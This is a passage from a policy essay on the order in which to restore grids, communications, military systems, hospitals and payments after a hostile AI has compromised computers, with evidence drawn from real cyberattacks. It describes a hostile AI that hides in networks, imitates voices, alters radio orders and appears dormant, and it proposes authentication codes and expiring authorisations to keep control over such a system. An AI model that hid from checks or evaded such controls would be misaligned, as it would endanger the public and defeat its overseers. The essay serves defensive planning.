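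Electricity markets can be restored last because power stations could follow a printed schedule for a time, and companies could settle the bills months later. Guttromson and colleagues recommend that operators continually prepare emergency schedules that set how much each power station should generate if communications fail. Electricity would cost more, but the supply would continue.

### Grids with many inverters

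The evidence for manual control comes mostly from grids with large power stations that have staffed control rooms. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Guttromson and colleagues wrote their report because the growth of solar power was making grids depend more on controls that act over long distances. *Situational Awareness*, from ReliabilityFirst, one of the bodies that oversee the US grid, similarly says that accurate energy management systems will matter more as the energy transition continues. Neither source tested a restart, so the rest of the argument relies on how the equipment works.

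The number of sites is one difficulty. An operator can request 3,000 megawatts from three large power stations with three phone calls. Getting the same power from 10-megawatt solar farms would take 300 calls, and most of those sites are unstaffed. In December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept generating, but the local grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. That would be dangerous during a black start, when operators have to match supply to demand on a small, isolated section of the grid that is easily destabilized.

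Rooftop solar panels make it harder to add small loads. They shut down in a blackout and start again some minutes after power returns. If an operator connects a district using 15 megawatts, its panels might then start supplying 8 megawatts, which cuts the load on the grid to 7 megawatts and pushes the frequency up.

Most inverters also need a live grid to follow, so they can't start a dead one. Spain has a lot of solar power, but in April 2025 its engineers restarted the grid from hydroelectric plants and power lines from abroad. A newer kind, the *grid-forming* inverter, sets its own voltage and frequency, and a battery with one can serve as a black-start generator. Batteries could make a restart easier, since they react faster than any governor and can absorb surplus power as well as supply it.

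A person can't operate an inverter by hand, because its current has to be switched on and off thousands of times a second. Software does the switching, so that software is part of the trusted computing base of any island that depends on the inverter. After a hostile AI attack, a grid-forming battery is therefore a good black-start source only if someone has already checked its firmware and locked out remote updates. An old hydroelectric plant, by contrast, may need almost no software to start.

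The simplest precaution is to leave most solar and wind plants disconnected until the island is large enough to absorb changes in their output, then reconnect them in groups as remote control returns. A region with enough hydroelectric or gas-fired plants can do this, but one that has closed most of them would need automatic control much earlier. The utilities' confidence in 2017 is weak evidence of how such a region would cope.

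### The smallest set to restore first

For a grid with some conventional power stations, the evidence supports restoring four digital functions before any others:

1. Voice links between the control room, the black-start plants, the next plants on the path, the staffed substations and the neighbouring grids. Guttromson and colleagues advise control rooms to reach power stations first and substations second.
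2. The governors and voltage controls of the generators on one cranking path, with a second path that uses equipment from another maker.
3. The protective relays on that path. Without them, a fault could destroy a transformer that nobody can replace for months.
4. One computer with no network connection, to calculate how much load the island can take next. The 2017 study suggests keeping the same spreadsheet as a laminated sheet in case no computer is available.

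Checking the relays is probably the largest job. If a region has 60 substations with ten relays each, and ten specialists can each check six relays a day against paper records of their settings, checking all 600 would take ten days. If the first cranking path runs through eight substations, the specialists can check its 80 relays in less than a day and a half, then check the rest while power flows along that path.

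At this stage, staff at the plants and substations can read frequency and voltage from instruments without SCADA. Read-only SCADA data from the most important substations should probably come next, then remote switching, and then automatic generation control when the islands join. This order assumes enough trained people to staff the substations. A region that keeps one person at each of the 60 substations on its restoration paths, in 12-hour shifts, needs 120 people a day. If it has only 50, its checkers would have to clear a basic version of SCADA early for the substations it can't staff.

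## Communications and defence

Grid crews, hospitals and armies have to talk to one another before they can do much else, but they don't need the telephone network or the internet for that. Planners can divide communications into layers by how much equipment and software each needs, then restore the simplest layers while checkers work on the rest.

### Four layers

| Layer | What it carries | Smallest version | Main weakness |
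|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Announcements to the public | A microphone, an AM transmitter, a generator and people's battery radios | Anyone with a transmitter can imitate it |
| Voice between recovery teams | Orders, readings, questions | Analogue two-way radios | Only one person can speak at a time on each channel |
| Low-rate data | Short texts and lists | A radio, a modem and a single-purpose computer | Too slow for pictures or software |
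| Mobile and internet | Everything people are used to | A network core, base stations, routers and people's phones | Too much software to audit quickly |

An analogue transmitter can broadcast a voice to cheap battery radios without any software. Most stations now use computers to store programmes and send them to the transmitter, but an announcer could bypass these computers by taking a microphone to the transmitter site. FEMA, the US emergency agency, supports 77 radio stations with backup power, which together can reach more than 90 per cent of the population. Phone alerts would reach people without a radio, but each alert is limited to 360 characters and needs a working mobile network.

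Recovery teams need two-way radio so that they can answer. Handheld sets reach a few kilometres. Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands. An old analogue set has almost nothing to audit, but the digital networks that police and ambulance crews use rely on central servers and encryption. In 2023, Dutch researchers showed that one cipher in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries, had a hidden weakness that cut its effective key from 80 bits to 32, short enough to crack quickly. Crews might do better to speak without encryption on analogue radio and prove who they are with codes, although the AI could listen.

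Low-rate data relieves crowded voice channels. If each of the 60 substations reported its voltages in a two-minute call, one round would take two hours on a single shared channel. If each sent a 200-character text, a link running at 300 bits a second would carry all 60 in under six minutes. The computer at each end only has to accept text, send it and print what arrives, so its software could be small enough for the team of four to audit in about a week.

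Mobile service is much harder to cut back. Every mobile network has a core, the central system that keeps track of phones, decides which may connect and routes their calls. A University of Florida team sent random and malformed messages to seven core programs for 4G and 5G and found more than a hundred exploitable flaws, according to CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows*. Most would let an attacker cut off service across an area, and a few would give remote access to the core. The team had to build its own testing tool because existing ones worked badly on mobile networks. It couldn't find anyone responsible for some of the software, and its lead author, a student, wrote most of the fixes. The researchers expect that others would find more flaws, so the city's fifty checkers could hardly certify a mobile core in a few weeks.

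### Fallbacks that already exist

CISA runs the American SHARES programme, which links more than 3,000 shortwave stations belonging to several hundred government bodies and companies. They can exchange voice messages and short emails when telephones fail. Together, the stations could carry less traffic than their number suggests. If 3,000 stations shared 30 voice channels equally, each would have 36 seconds an hour to speak. Shortwave reception also varies with the time of day and solar activity, so stations need operators who know which frequency to try next.

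Satellite phones are easier to use but also have limited capacity. Each satellite in Iridium's original network could carry about 1,100 calls at once, over an area some 4,500 kilometres across. Satellite networks also depend on ground stations and the software in customers' equipment. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by Viasat. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) lists Viasat among the companies that a Chinese hacking group later compromised, so planners can't assume that a satellite link is uncompromised.

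Couriers are slow to arrive but can carry far more. The table compares ideal sending times, ignoring errors and link setup time.

| Channel | One 200-character report | 10 gigabytes of clean software |
|---|---|---|
| Voice radio | About 15 seconds | Impossible |
| Shortwave data, 300 bits a second | 5 seconds | About 8 years |
| Satellite phone data, 2,400 bits a second | Less than a second | About 13 months |
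| Courier with a memory stick, 100 km by road | 2 hours | 2 hours |

It makes sense to send orders by radio and have couriers carry software by road, much as Maersk flew its directory from Ghana. The couriers can also carry the printed codes used to authenticate radio messages.

### Proving that a message is genuine

People on a bad radio line normally recognise one another by voice, which an AI can copy. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues were fake.

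The simplest defence is a printed sheet of random challenges and replies. The control room reads out a challenge, and the crew must give the reply printed beside it. If replies have four digits, an impostor has one chance in 10,000 of guessing correctly. The control room must use each pair only once, because the AI may have recorded the last exchange. A correct reply proves that someone with the sheet is on the line, but it does not protect what they say afterwards. An AI that controlled the link could let the challenge and reply through, then change "open breaker 12" to "close breaker 12".

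Staff can prevent this by tying the code to the order. Suppose the day's sheet lists 20 possible orders, each with its own random group of five letters, and the sender transmits only the letters. There are about 11.9 million such groups, so a random guess has roughly one chance in 600,000 of matching an order on the sheet. For orders that nobody could list in advance, a small offline device can combine the text with a secret key to produce a short code, which the receiver's device recalculates. If the text has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ.

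Both methods need secrets that a courier has delivered beforehand. A control room that talks separately to 60 substations needs 60 secrets, but giving every pair of the 61 sites its own secret takes 1,830. Routing messages through the control room is easier, but an attacker who stole its sheets of secrets could then impersonate any site.

Public announcements need a different method, because millions of people can't keep a shared secret. A government could add a *digital signature* to each announcement using a private key, and anyone could verify it with a published key. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it adds under two seconds to a message at 300 bits a second. Citizens' phones would not be trusted to verify it, but a town hall with one checked device could receive the signed text, verify it and pin a printed copy to the door. People who doubted something they heard on the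 radio could compare it with the printed copy.

In 2013, hackers got into the alert equipment of several American television stations, reportedly by using default passwords, and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Few people believed it, but a hostile AI would choose a more plausible message. Genuine senders can also send false alerts. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the state that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

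### Trying to remove Salt Typhoon

The carriers' ordinary networks would be worth restoring early if someone could show that the attacker was no longer in them. American companies and officials have been trying to show this since 2024 for Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. The group got into at least nine US telecoms companies, collected records of who was calling whom and, in a few cases, listened to calls and read texts. The government began investigating in late spring 2024 and confirmed that December that the group still had access, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

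The table shows what officials and carriers said about removing the hackers from telecom systems. The statements come, in order, from The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*, Cybersecurity Dive (both carriers), Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025), and CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* and *FBI* (2026).

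| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | A senior US official | "We cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted" |
| End of December 2024 | AT&T | Detects no activity by state hackers "at this time" |
| End of December 2024 | Verizon | Has contained the incident, and an outside security firm agrees |
| May 2025 | FBI | Largely contained, but waiting for carriers to say whether they have eradicated the group |
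| Mid-2025 | Brett Leatherman, FBI cyber chief | Largely contained and "dormant" |
| February 2026 | Michael Machtinger, FBI | The threat is "still very, very much ongoing" |

AT&T's statement covers only what the company detected, so intruders could still be there. Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House cyber official, said that the group erased logs and that many companies had not kept adequate ones, Cybersecurity Dive reports. When logs are poor, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the intruders are gone. Suppose a carrier starts by thinking there is an even chance that they remain. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 29 per cent if the search would detect them 60 per cent of the time, but only to 44 per cent if it would detect them 20 per cent of the time.

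"Dormant" isn't very reassuring either, since a contained AI waiting for networks to reopen would also look dormant. Leatherman said that the longer intruders stay, the more ways they can create to keep their access, and that they can turn that access from spying to destruction.

The amount of work is another obstacle. Clearing one carrier would probably mean examining tens of thousands of machines, according to CyberScoop. The imaginary city's checkers, examining 200 a day, would need 150 days to get through 30,000. Many carriers grew by buying others, so they run a mixture of old and new equipment that gives attackers many ways back in. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the number of exposed devices of the kinds the group reportedly targets fell by only 25 per cent in the six months after October 2024, though not every exposed device is vulnerable.

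Singapore has given the clearest public measure of the labour involved. Its four main telecoms operators detected a different group, UNC3886, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says that more than 100 defenders then worked on the response for over eleven months. That is about 90 person-years if they all worked full time, which they may not have. The defenders have since closed the access points and added monitoring for attempts to return, according to Computer Weekly. The rest of Singapore's economy was running normally during the response.

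T-Mobile fared better because it caught the intrusion early. In 2024 its staff noticed suspicious activity that appeared to come from a router in California, but that router was switched off. According to PhoneArena (2026), they traced the activity to another company's router in Chicago, which someone had disguised as the Californian one, and used scissors to cut the cable to the T-Mobile device near Seattle that it was communicating with. The attackers had already left. Cutting a cable reliably ends a connection, but the staff had to find the right cable first, and the disguise had led them to the wrong router.

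As of 2026, no independent public evidence shows that Salt Typhoon has left US carriers' networks. AT&T and Verizon told Senator Maria Cantwell that the security firm Mandiant had assessed their networks, but refused to give her the assessments, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. This account comes from Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the FCC's Republican majority when it withdrew security rules for carriers in November 2025. The FCC (2025) called the rules unlawful and ineffective, and said that carriers had shown it that they had strengthened their security. The carriers may well be right, but outsiders can't check. In August, a House committee reported that three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment in the United States after regulators tried to remove them, and that one of their networks appeared in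 routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*. The committee did not allege that the Chinese carriers' employees took part.

The same difficulty applies to the tools that carriers use to manage their networks. Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, exploited previously unknown flaws in systems that control many routers or computers at once, so it did not have to move from machine to machine, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). In several cases it erased or altered the logs. A carrier recovering from a hostile AI would have to check these management systems before the routers, just as a company checks the server that sets up its laptops before it checks the laptops.

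It seems safest to assume that carriers' networks could not be trusted for a year or more. Teams could still use them for traffic that they encrypt and authenticate themselves on checked devices. Axios reports that American officials gave similar advice in December 2024, when they told government employees to use encrypted calls and texts because intruders were still inside carriers' networks.

### What defence needs first

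Most of the software that armed forces run, such as payroll and stock control, can wait. Four functions are more urgent: warning of attack, command links, control of nuclear weapons, and the means to disable the forces' own compromised machines.

The United States watches for missile launches with infrared satellites and tracks missiles with radar, and it compares the two before trusting either. This helped in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made warning displays show Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers found that the satellites and radars themselves had detected nothing. A hostile AI could produce false warnings on purpose or hide real ones, so the smallest trustworthy warning system is probably a few sensor sites with checked displays and staff who report by authenticated voice. The central computers that combine the sites' data can be restored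 later.

Command links don't need much capacity. Orders to launch or stand down are short coded messages, so they can use the low-rate layer. Submerged submarines receive messages by very low frequency radio, which carries very little data.

Control of nuclear weapons must prevent any launch without a valid order and ensure that a valid order gets through. Preventing unauthorised launch is more urgent after a compromise, and much of it depends on locks, codes and people at the weapons themselves. The delivery of valid orders can fail for a while without disaster. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off launch crews in Wyoming from normal contact with 50 missiles for about 45 minutes, but aircraft could still have sent the launch command.

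Compromised drones and vehicles are dangerous for as long as they can move. A remote off switch needs a working link, and an AI that captured the switch could disable an army. Gruetzemacher suggests instead that autonomous robots should need periodic cryptographic authorisation from systems that people control, and that hardware or firmware should enforce this so that other software can't override it. A robot would stop when its authorisation expired. If each authorisation lasted 24 hours, a compromised drone could keep operating for at most a day after its owners stopped renewing it. But if the links failed or an enemy jammed them for three days, every uncompromised drone would stop too. Staff could load longer authorisations by hand at the base when they expected to lose contact.

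Most existing drones have no such mechanism. When machines are on the ground, soldiers can remove the batteries, withhold fuel and lock up the ammunition without the help of auditors. Planners should do that first and check the software later, starting with the machines they expect to need.

### Old nuclear systems and their replacements

Much US nuclear command equipment is old and isolated, so it may need less checking. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that a system for sending messages to nuclear forces ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with a modern storage device in 2019 but kept the rest of the design. The officer in charge of maintaining the system said at the time that something without an IP address can't be hacked.

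He was right that a hostile AI couldn't reach such a machine over the internet. But an insider or an infected maintenance tool might compromise it, and isolation doesn't protect against a flaw already in a replacement part. Old equipment also wears out, and fewer people each year know how to repair it.

In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising US nuclear command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years. Newer systems can carry more information and should be easier to maintain, but they will probably contain far more software and more connections. The details needed to determine inspection times are secret, but a country might be able to trust its 1970s system after a few days of inspection, while the replacement could need months unless its designers keep a small separate core.

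In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed something like a minimal core for conventional forces. The military would set apart a small part of the force, for example 20 aircraft chosen by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, and protect it from cyberattack separately from the rest. Checking the whole force would take too long. The F-35 fighter alone has about eight million lines of code, and 300 reviewers reading a combined 225,000 lines a day would need 71 days to read it twice.

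### Should defence come first?

Those who would put defence first argue that a state that can't detect or respond to an attack invites one, and that its rivals might take the chance to seize territory. The attack on Viasat on the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that states do combine cyberattacks with war. They also argue that compromised weapons are a direct danger, unlike a bank that has lost its records. There is some evidence for this worry, since the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that two testers got into a US weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

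Opponents reply that a government can't restore military systems first, because forces depend on civilian services. The same office found in 2009 that 31 of the Pentagon's 34 most critical assets relied mainly on the commercial electricity grid. Volt Typhoon's choice of targets suggests that attackers know about this dependence. According to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, the group focused on Hawaii, California and Texas, and the researchers who tracked it think it was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific.

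Opponents also argue that the specialists who could clear a fighter's software could be clearing telephone exchanges and hospital servers instead, and that people would die waiting for those systems. Military and civilian work do draw on some of the same specialists in practice. Singapore's armed forces, for example, lent staff from their Digital and Intelligence Service to the telecoms operation.

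The claim that weakness invites attack is hard to test. If the AI had spread worldwide, rivals would be dealing with it too and might not want to invade. Some deterrents would also survive the loss of nearly all computing on land. Britain always has a submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea, and its captain carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government is destroyed. But these points apply mainly to deliberate attacks by other nuclear states or on countries with such submarines. A small country with a hostile neighbour and no nuclear weapons has more reason to fear invasion.

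Smith's rule can narrow the dispute. In the earlier example, the ratio of harm rate to days of work was 5 for water, 4.5 for the payments core, 3 for hospital records and 0.75 for the rest of banking. Suppose that each day without warning and command links adds a one in 100,000 chance of a war that does 4 million units of harm. The harm rate is then 40, and if a small defence core that provides those links takes ten days to check, its ratio is 4, which puts it after payments and before hospital records. If the chance of war were less than three-quarters of that guess, hospital records would go before the defence core, and if it were more than one and a quarter times the guess, the defence core would go before water. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely, so the rule can't settle where the defence core belongs.

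The order is much clearer for everything else the armed forces own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rest has a harm rate of 20 and takes 390 days to check. Dividing harm by time gives a ratio of about 0.05, and the rest would still come last if the harm were ten times worse. This illustrates why "defence first" is too broad a demand. People who disagree about the risk of war could agree to check the warning sites and command links early, immobilise suspect weapons by hand, and leave most of the fleet until civilian services are back.

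A direct link to rival governments, like the teleprinter hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, would reduce the risk of war and take very little checking. The two sides encrypted the hotline with tapes of random characters, which each delivered to the other through its embassy. A government recovering from a hostile AI could use such a link to explain that a drone over the border was no longer under its control. In RAND's exercise, the players could not agree in the first turn whether China or an AI had attacked them, and a rival government that saw the same events might be just as unsure.

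## Hospitals and payments, and how long paper can replace them

Hospitals and banks ran on paper within living memory, but returning to it may be too harmful or difficult to justify leaving their computers until late in a recovery. When Irish hospitals went back to paper for weeks in 2021, care continued, but patients suffered from the first day. Ireland also got by without most of its banks for about half a year in 1970, but a country with few chequebooks and little cash would find that much harder.

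### What stops when a hospital loses its computers

Doctors and nurses can examine patients, operate and write notes without a computer. They need computers mainly for information that comes from somewhere else, such as a laboratory, a scanner or last year's records.

| Function | What stops | What staff can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Requests and results no longer travel between ward and laboratory | Write forms by hand and carry them both ways |
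| Imaging | Doctors can't see new scans on the ward, or old ones anywhere | Read new scans on the scanner's own screen |
| Drug orders | Prescriptions don't reach the pharmacy, and no program warns of allergies | Use paper charts and have a second person check them |
| Records | Staff can't look up a patient's history | Ask the patient or the family |
| Referrals and appointments | Nobody knows who is due, or for what | Wait for patients to arrive with their letters |

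The paper versions are slower, and whenever someone copies a name or a number by hand, they may copy it wrongly.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In March 2021 a member of staff opened a malicious spreadsheet. Criminals then spent eight weeks inside the network before setting off the Conti ransomware early on 14 May. The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the HSE commissioned.

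The HSE switched off all its systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This shut the attackers out, but hospitals lost patient records, laboratory systems, imaging, email and networked telephones all at once. That morning, 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled some services. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres, in some cases because staff could not see patients' treatment plans. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected.

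Some of the trouble came from staff not knowing basic facts. One hospital could not tell who had an appointment unless patients brought their letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, not knowing that another team had already operated.

The HSE had no list of its most important clinical systems, so it worked out the restoration order as it went. Its identity system, which checks who may log in, came back within days. Technicians then started on seven clinical applications that the HSE had listed earlier to comply with an EU security directive. On 19 May clinicians rearranged the list. From 21 May, when the teams moved into one building, they restored whole clinical services, along with everything each one depended on, instead of single applications. Sidney's scheduling method similarly compares groups of functions instead of single ones.

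| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community care applications restored | Business applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

After a month the HSE had restored a larger share of its business applications than of its hospital ones. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the percentages count every application equally and the business ones may have been easier to restore. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, 1,075 of 1,087 applications were back. The average victim resolves an attack in 70 days, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General.

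The HSE was lucky to need only 130 days. On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a key that would decrypt its files. PwC thinks that without the key the HSE would probably have taken considerably longer to recover and lost data permanently, because the attack had encrypted some of the backups and staff copied data to offline tape only occasionally. The HSE also had help from the army and several security firms. A country recovering from a hostile AI could not count on getting a key or on help from security firms.

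With these advantages the HSE recovered more than 87,000 systems, or about 670 a day. The imaginary city's fifty checkers would need more than 14 months to check that many, and they would be looking for something better hidden than Conti. The HSE also had too few people who knew its systems. Its heavy reliance on a few IT staff slowed the recovery, and managers brought in occupational health because they feared burnout.

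Staff also reconnected at least one suspect machine before anyone had confirmed it was clean. One hospital had radiotherapy running again within a week because a firm it hired had found its systems unaffected. But PwC lists that hospital among those where investigators found encrypted files, so the firm may have missed something or checked only part of the network. Restarting early was probably right for the cancer patients, and the attackers had already lost their access, but it would have been much riskier with a hostile AI still active.

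PwC concludes that the services that relied on paper records were arguably the best prepared for a long outage, though it sees this as a sign of how much modernising the HSE still had to do. Maternity hospitals with electronic records had planned only for short interruptions. Using paper also created a backlog. When PwC reported in December, staff were still matching the temporary record numbers they had given patients to the permanent records. If a hospital fills in 1,000 forms a day for 60 days, and clerks can then type up 500 a day on top of their usual work, they will need another 120 days to catch up. During that time, a doctor who reads only the computer record may miss something important.

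### Blood testing in south-east London

A hospital can lose an essential function while its own computers still work. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for King's College Hospital, Guy's and St Thomas', and family doctors in south-east London. Synnovis could process far fewer tests, and many family doctors could not order blood tests. The table shows what the two hospital trusts postponed, using figures from Claims Journal (2024), Digital Health's *Over 6,000 operations and appointments delayed by London cyber attack* (2024), Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack* and Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025).

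| Period | Outpatient appointments postponed | Operations and other procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| First count, mid-June | More than 700 | More than 800 |
| Fourth week, 24–30 June | 1,517 | 136 |
| Eleventh week, 12–18 August | 29 | 3 |
| Whole incident | 10,152 | 1,710 |

By the fourth week the trusts were postponing far fewer operations but about twice as many outpatient appointments. They had probably given the tests they could get to surgical patients, whose need was greater. Other laboratories also helped. NHS London's medical director credited these mutual aid arrangements with keeping planned operations and transplants going, according to Digital Health's *GP blood testing restored three months after Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). The harm from lost operations therefore fell long before Synnovis rebuilt its main computer systems in mid-August. If a hostile AI had reached every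 laboratory, the trusts could not have sent their samples elsewhere.

Synnovis restored testing for family doctors in three boroughs on 15 August and in the other three by 19 September. Blood transfusion took longer, and all services were back only in December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*. Transfusion depends on matching blood quickly, so in the meantime hospitals relied more on type O, which doctors can give to most patients without a full match, and the health service appealed for type O donors.

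About 1,100 of the delayed treatments were for cancer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* cites a count of nearly 600 safety incidents, 170 of which affected patients' care. In one case a patient died, and the hospital's investigation named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several causes. Investigators can link deaths to such delays only case by case, so an official count is likely to be too low.

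### How many patients die

Statistical comparison can find deaths that investigations of individual cases would miss. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces*, matched 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and numbers returned to normal within three weeks.

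To estimate deaths, the researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, and who could not easily go elsewhere, with patients who had gone home in the five weeks before. The first group tends to be sicker, so some difference in deaths would appear even without an attack. The researchers therefore subtracted the same difference at hospitals in the same state that escaped attack, leaving out the attacked hospital's neighbours because they were taking in its patients. They then repeated the calculation using hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison.

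| Patients | Extra deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Already admitted, compared with unattacked hospitals | 7.7 | 21% |
| Already admitted, compared with hospitals attacked later | 12 | 36% |
| Already admitted, severe attacks only | 12.8 to 18.7 | 36 to 55% |
| Black patients already admitted | 22.0 to 22.7 | 62 to 73% |
| Admitted in the first week of the attack | 4.3 to 5.4 | 13 to 15% |

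A hospital with 300 such patients when the attack began would therefore expect two to four extra deaths among them. The lowest estimate is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time if attacks had no effect. The journal version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces* (2026), gives a rise of 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The figure is higher, probably because Neprash and colleagues now compare against hospitals attacked later, a comparison that gave the larger of the earlier estimates.

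The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Attacks may therefore have hastened some deaths by a few weeks, or kept in hospital some dying patients who would otherwise have gone home. A real effect could also be hard to detect among the many other deaths in that period. The estimates provide little evidence about outages as long as Ireland's or about younger patients.

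Nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals turned away, and McGlave and colleagues found no extra deaths there. But researchers in San Diego found that during a four-week attack in 2021, more people in cardiac arrest arrived at neighbouring emergency departments and fewer of them recovered well, though the numbers were small. In both cases the neighbouring hospitals were still working. After an attack on every hospital in a region, ambulances would have nowhere better to go, so the harm during a recovery from a hostile AI would probably be greater than these studies found.

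### A hospital's minimal core

A hospital's essential job in an emergency is to treat people who would otherwise die or suffer lasting harm within days. The HSE set a similar priority when it told staff to concentrate on emergency, urgent and time-critical care. Staff can write requests and results on paper, but they need machines to measure the potassium in a blood sample or show a bleed in the brain. In the American data, hospitals' income from outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent in the first week, more than for any other type of outpatient service. The core therefore has to include the testing and scanning machines, but staff can carry the results by hand.

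The table sketches a core for one hospital in the imaginary city. The numbers of machines are invented.

| Part of the core | Machines | What staff do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Analysers for urgent blood tests and blood matching | 8 | Carry samples and printed results |
| X-ray and CT scanners, each with its own screen | 5 | Read scans at the machine and write a report |
| Radiotherapy machines with stored treatment plans | 2 | Book patients by telephone |
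| Read-only copies of patient summaries | 6 | Write all new notes on paper |
| Pharmacy stock and labels | 2 | Check allergies against the summaries |
| Lists of patients, appointments and operations | 2 | Update them in pencil |

Four such hospitals would need 100 machines, 60 of them medical devices. The fifty checkers could clear 100 ordinary computers in half a day, but checking a medical device such as an analyser takes someone who knows what a wrong result looks like. If each device takes one checker two days, the whole job takes 130 checker-days, or 2.6 days for all fifty, and longer if only a few of them can check the devices.

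None of these machines needs the shared directory that the HSE had to restore first, because each can have its own local password. Blood testing and matching should probably come back first, since the Synnovis attack showed how much surgery depends on them. Scanners come next, then radiotherapy, whose patients can usually wait a few days but not many weeks.

Hospitals can cheaply print the records that staff only need to read. Printing two pages a night for each of 400 inpatients, listing their drugs, allergies and blood group, takes 800 sheets. The Irish hospital would not have had to wait for patients to bring their letters if it had printed a list of the next month's appointments.

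### The three parts of a payment

A payment relies on a record of who owns what, a way to transfer money between accounts, and a way for a shop to accept cash or a card. These parts can fail separately, though banks normally do all this so quickly that it looks like one service. A Finnish regulation on Finlex, the country's legal database, already requires banks to plan separately for account information, transfers, card payments and cash. The times in the table are rough judgements.

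| Part | What goes wrong without it | Fallback | How long the fallback lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of balances | Nobody knows who can afford to pay | A protected copy of recent balances | As long as necessary, if the copy is clean |
| Transfers | Wages, pensions and suppliers' money don't arrive | Repeating last month's payments, or cheques | Weeks or months, with growing errors |
| Acceptance in shops | People can't buy food or fuel | Cash, or cards that work offline | About a week for cards, longer for cash if people have it |

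The record of balances and debts matters most, because cheques, offline cards and repeated wage payments all create claims that someone must later settle against it. If the record is wrong, every fallback that depends on it eventually fails. Regular payments are the easiest to keep up. After the attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), most staff still received their wages, but the HSE could not at first pay travel claims, and some student nurses got their grants late.

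### Ireland without its banks

Irish bank staff went on strike in 1966, 1970 and 1976. The longest strike closed the main retail banks for about six months from 1 May 1970. People kept writing cheques, though no bank could cash them. Shops and pubs accepted the cheques, used some to pay their suppliers, and cashed others from their tills. The Irish Times' *‘Of course I remember the bank strikes,’ my mother says* (2025) describes shopkeepers and publicans as "a second level of banking".

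Ordinary trade held up well. The economist Antoin Murphy found no evidence that retail sales fell, according to *The Cheque Republic* (2016), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Borrowing suffered more. The post quotes a builder with ten employees who said he would have been hiring thirty without the strike. Three weeks into the strike, firms were also struggling to get enough cash to pay wages because money had been draining out of the country, according to a report reprinted in The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970*.

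The usual explanation, that everyone knew everyone else, is only partly right. Ireland had about one pub for every 190 adults, so a publican often knew whose cheques were good. *A Graphic Novella*, a post by the commentator mmtmichael and a weak source, cites a publican who dealt only with regulars. It also says that people accepted cheques at 5 to 15 per cent below face value. But the accounts office at Dunnes, a large chain of shops, cashed cheques for people who were "mostly strangers" and judged each case individually.

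Other conditions probably mattered as much. Cheques were already familiar, some smaller banks stayed open, and notes and coins kept circulating. Electricity, telephones and deliveries were normal, so the shops had food. Above all, the banks' records were safe, so anyone who accepted a cheque could expect a bank to honour it one day if the writer had the money. After a hostile AI attack, a cheque would be worth much less because people would not know whether the balances were still correct.

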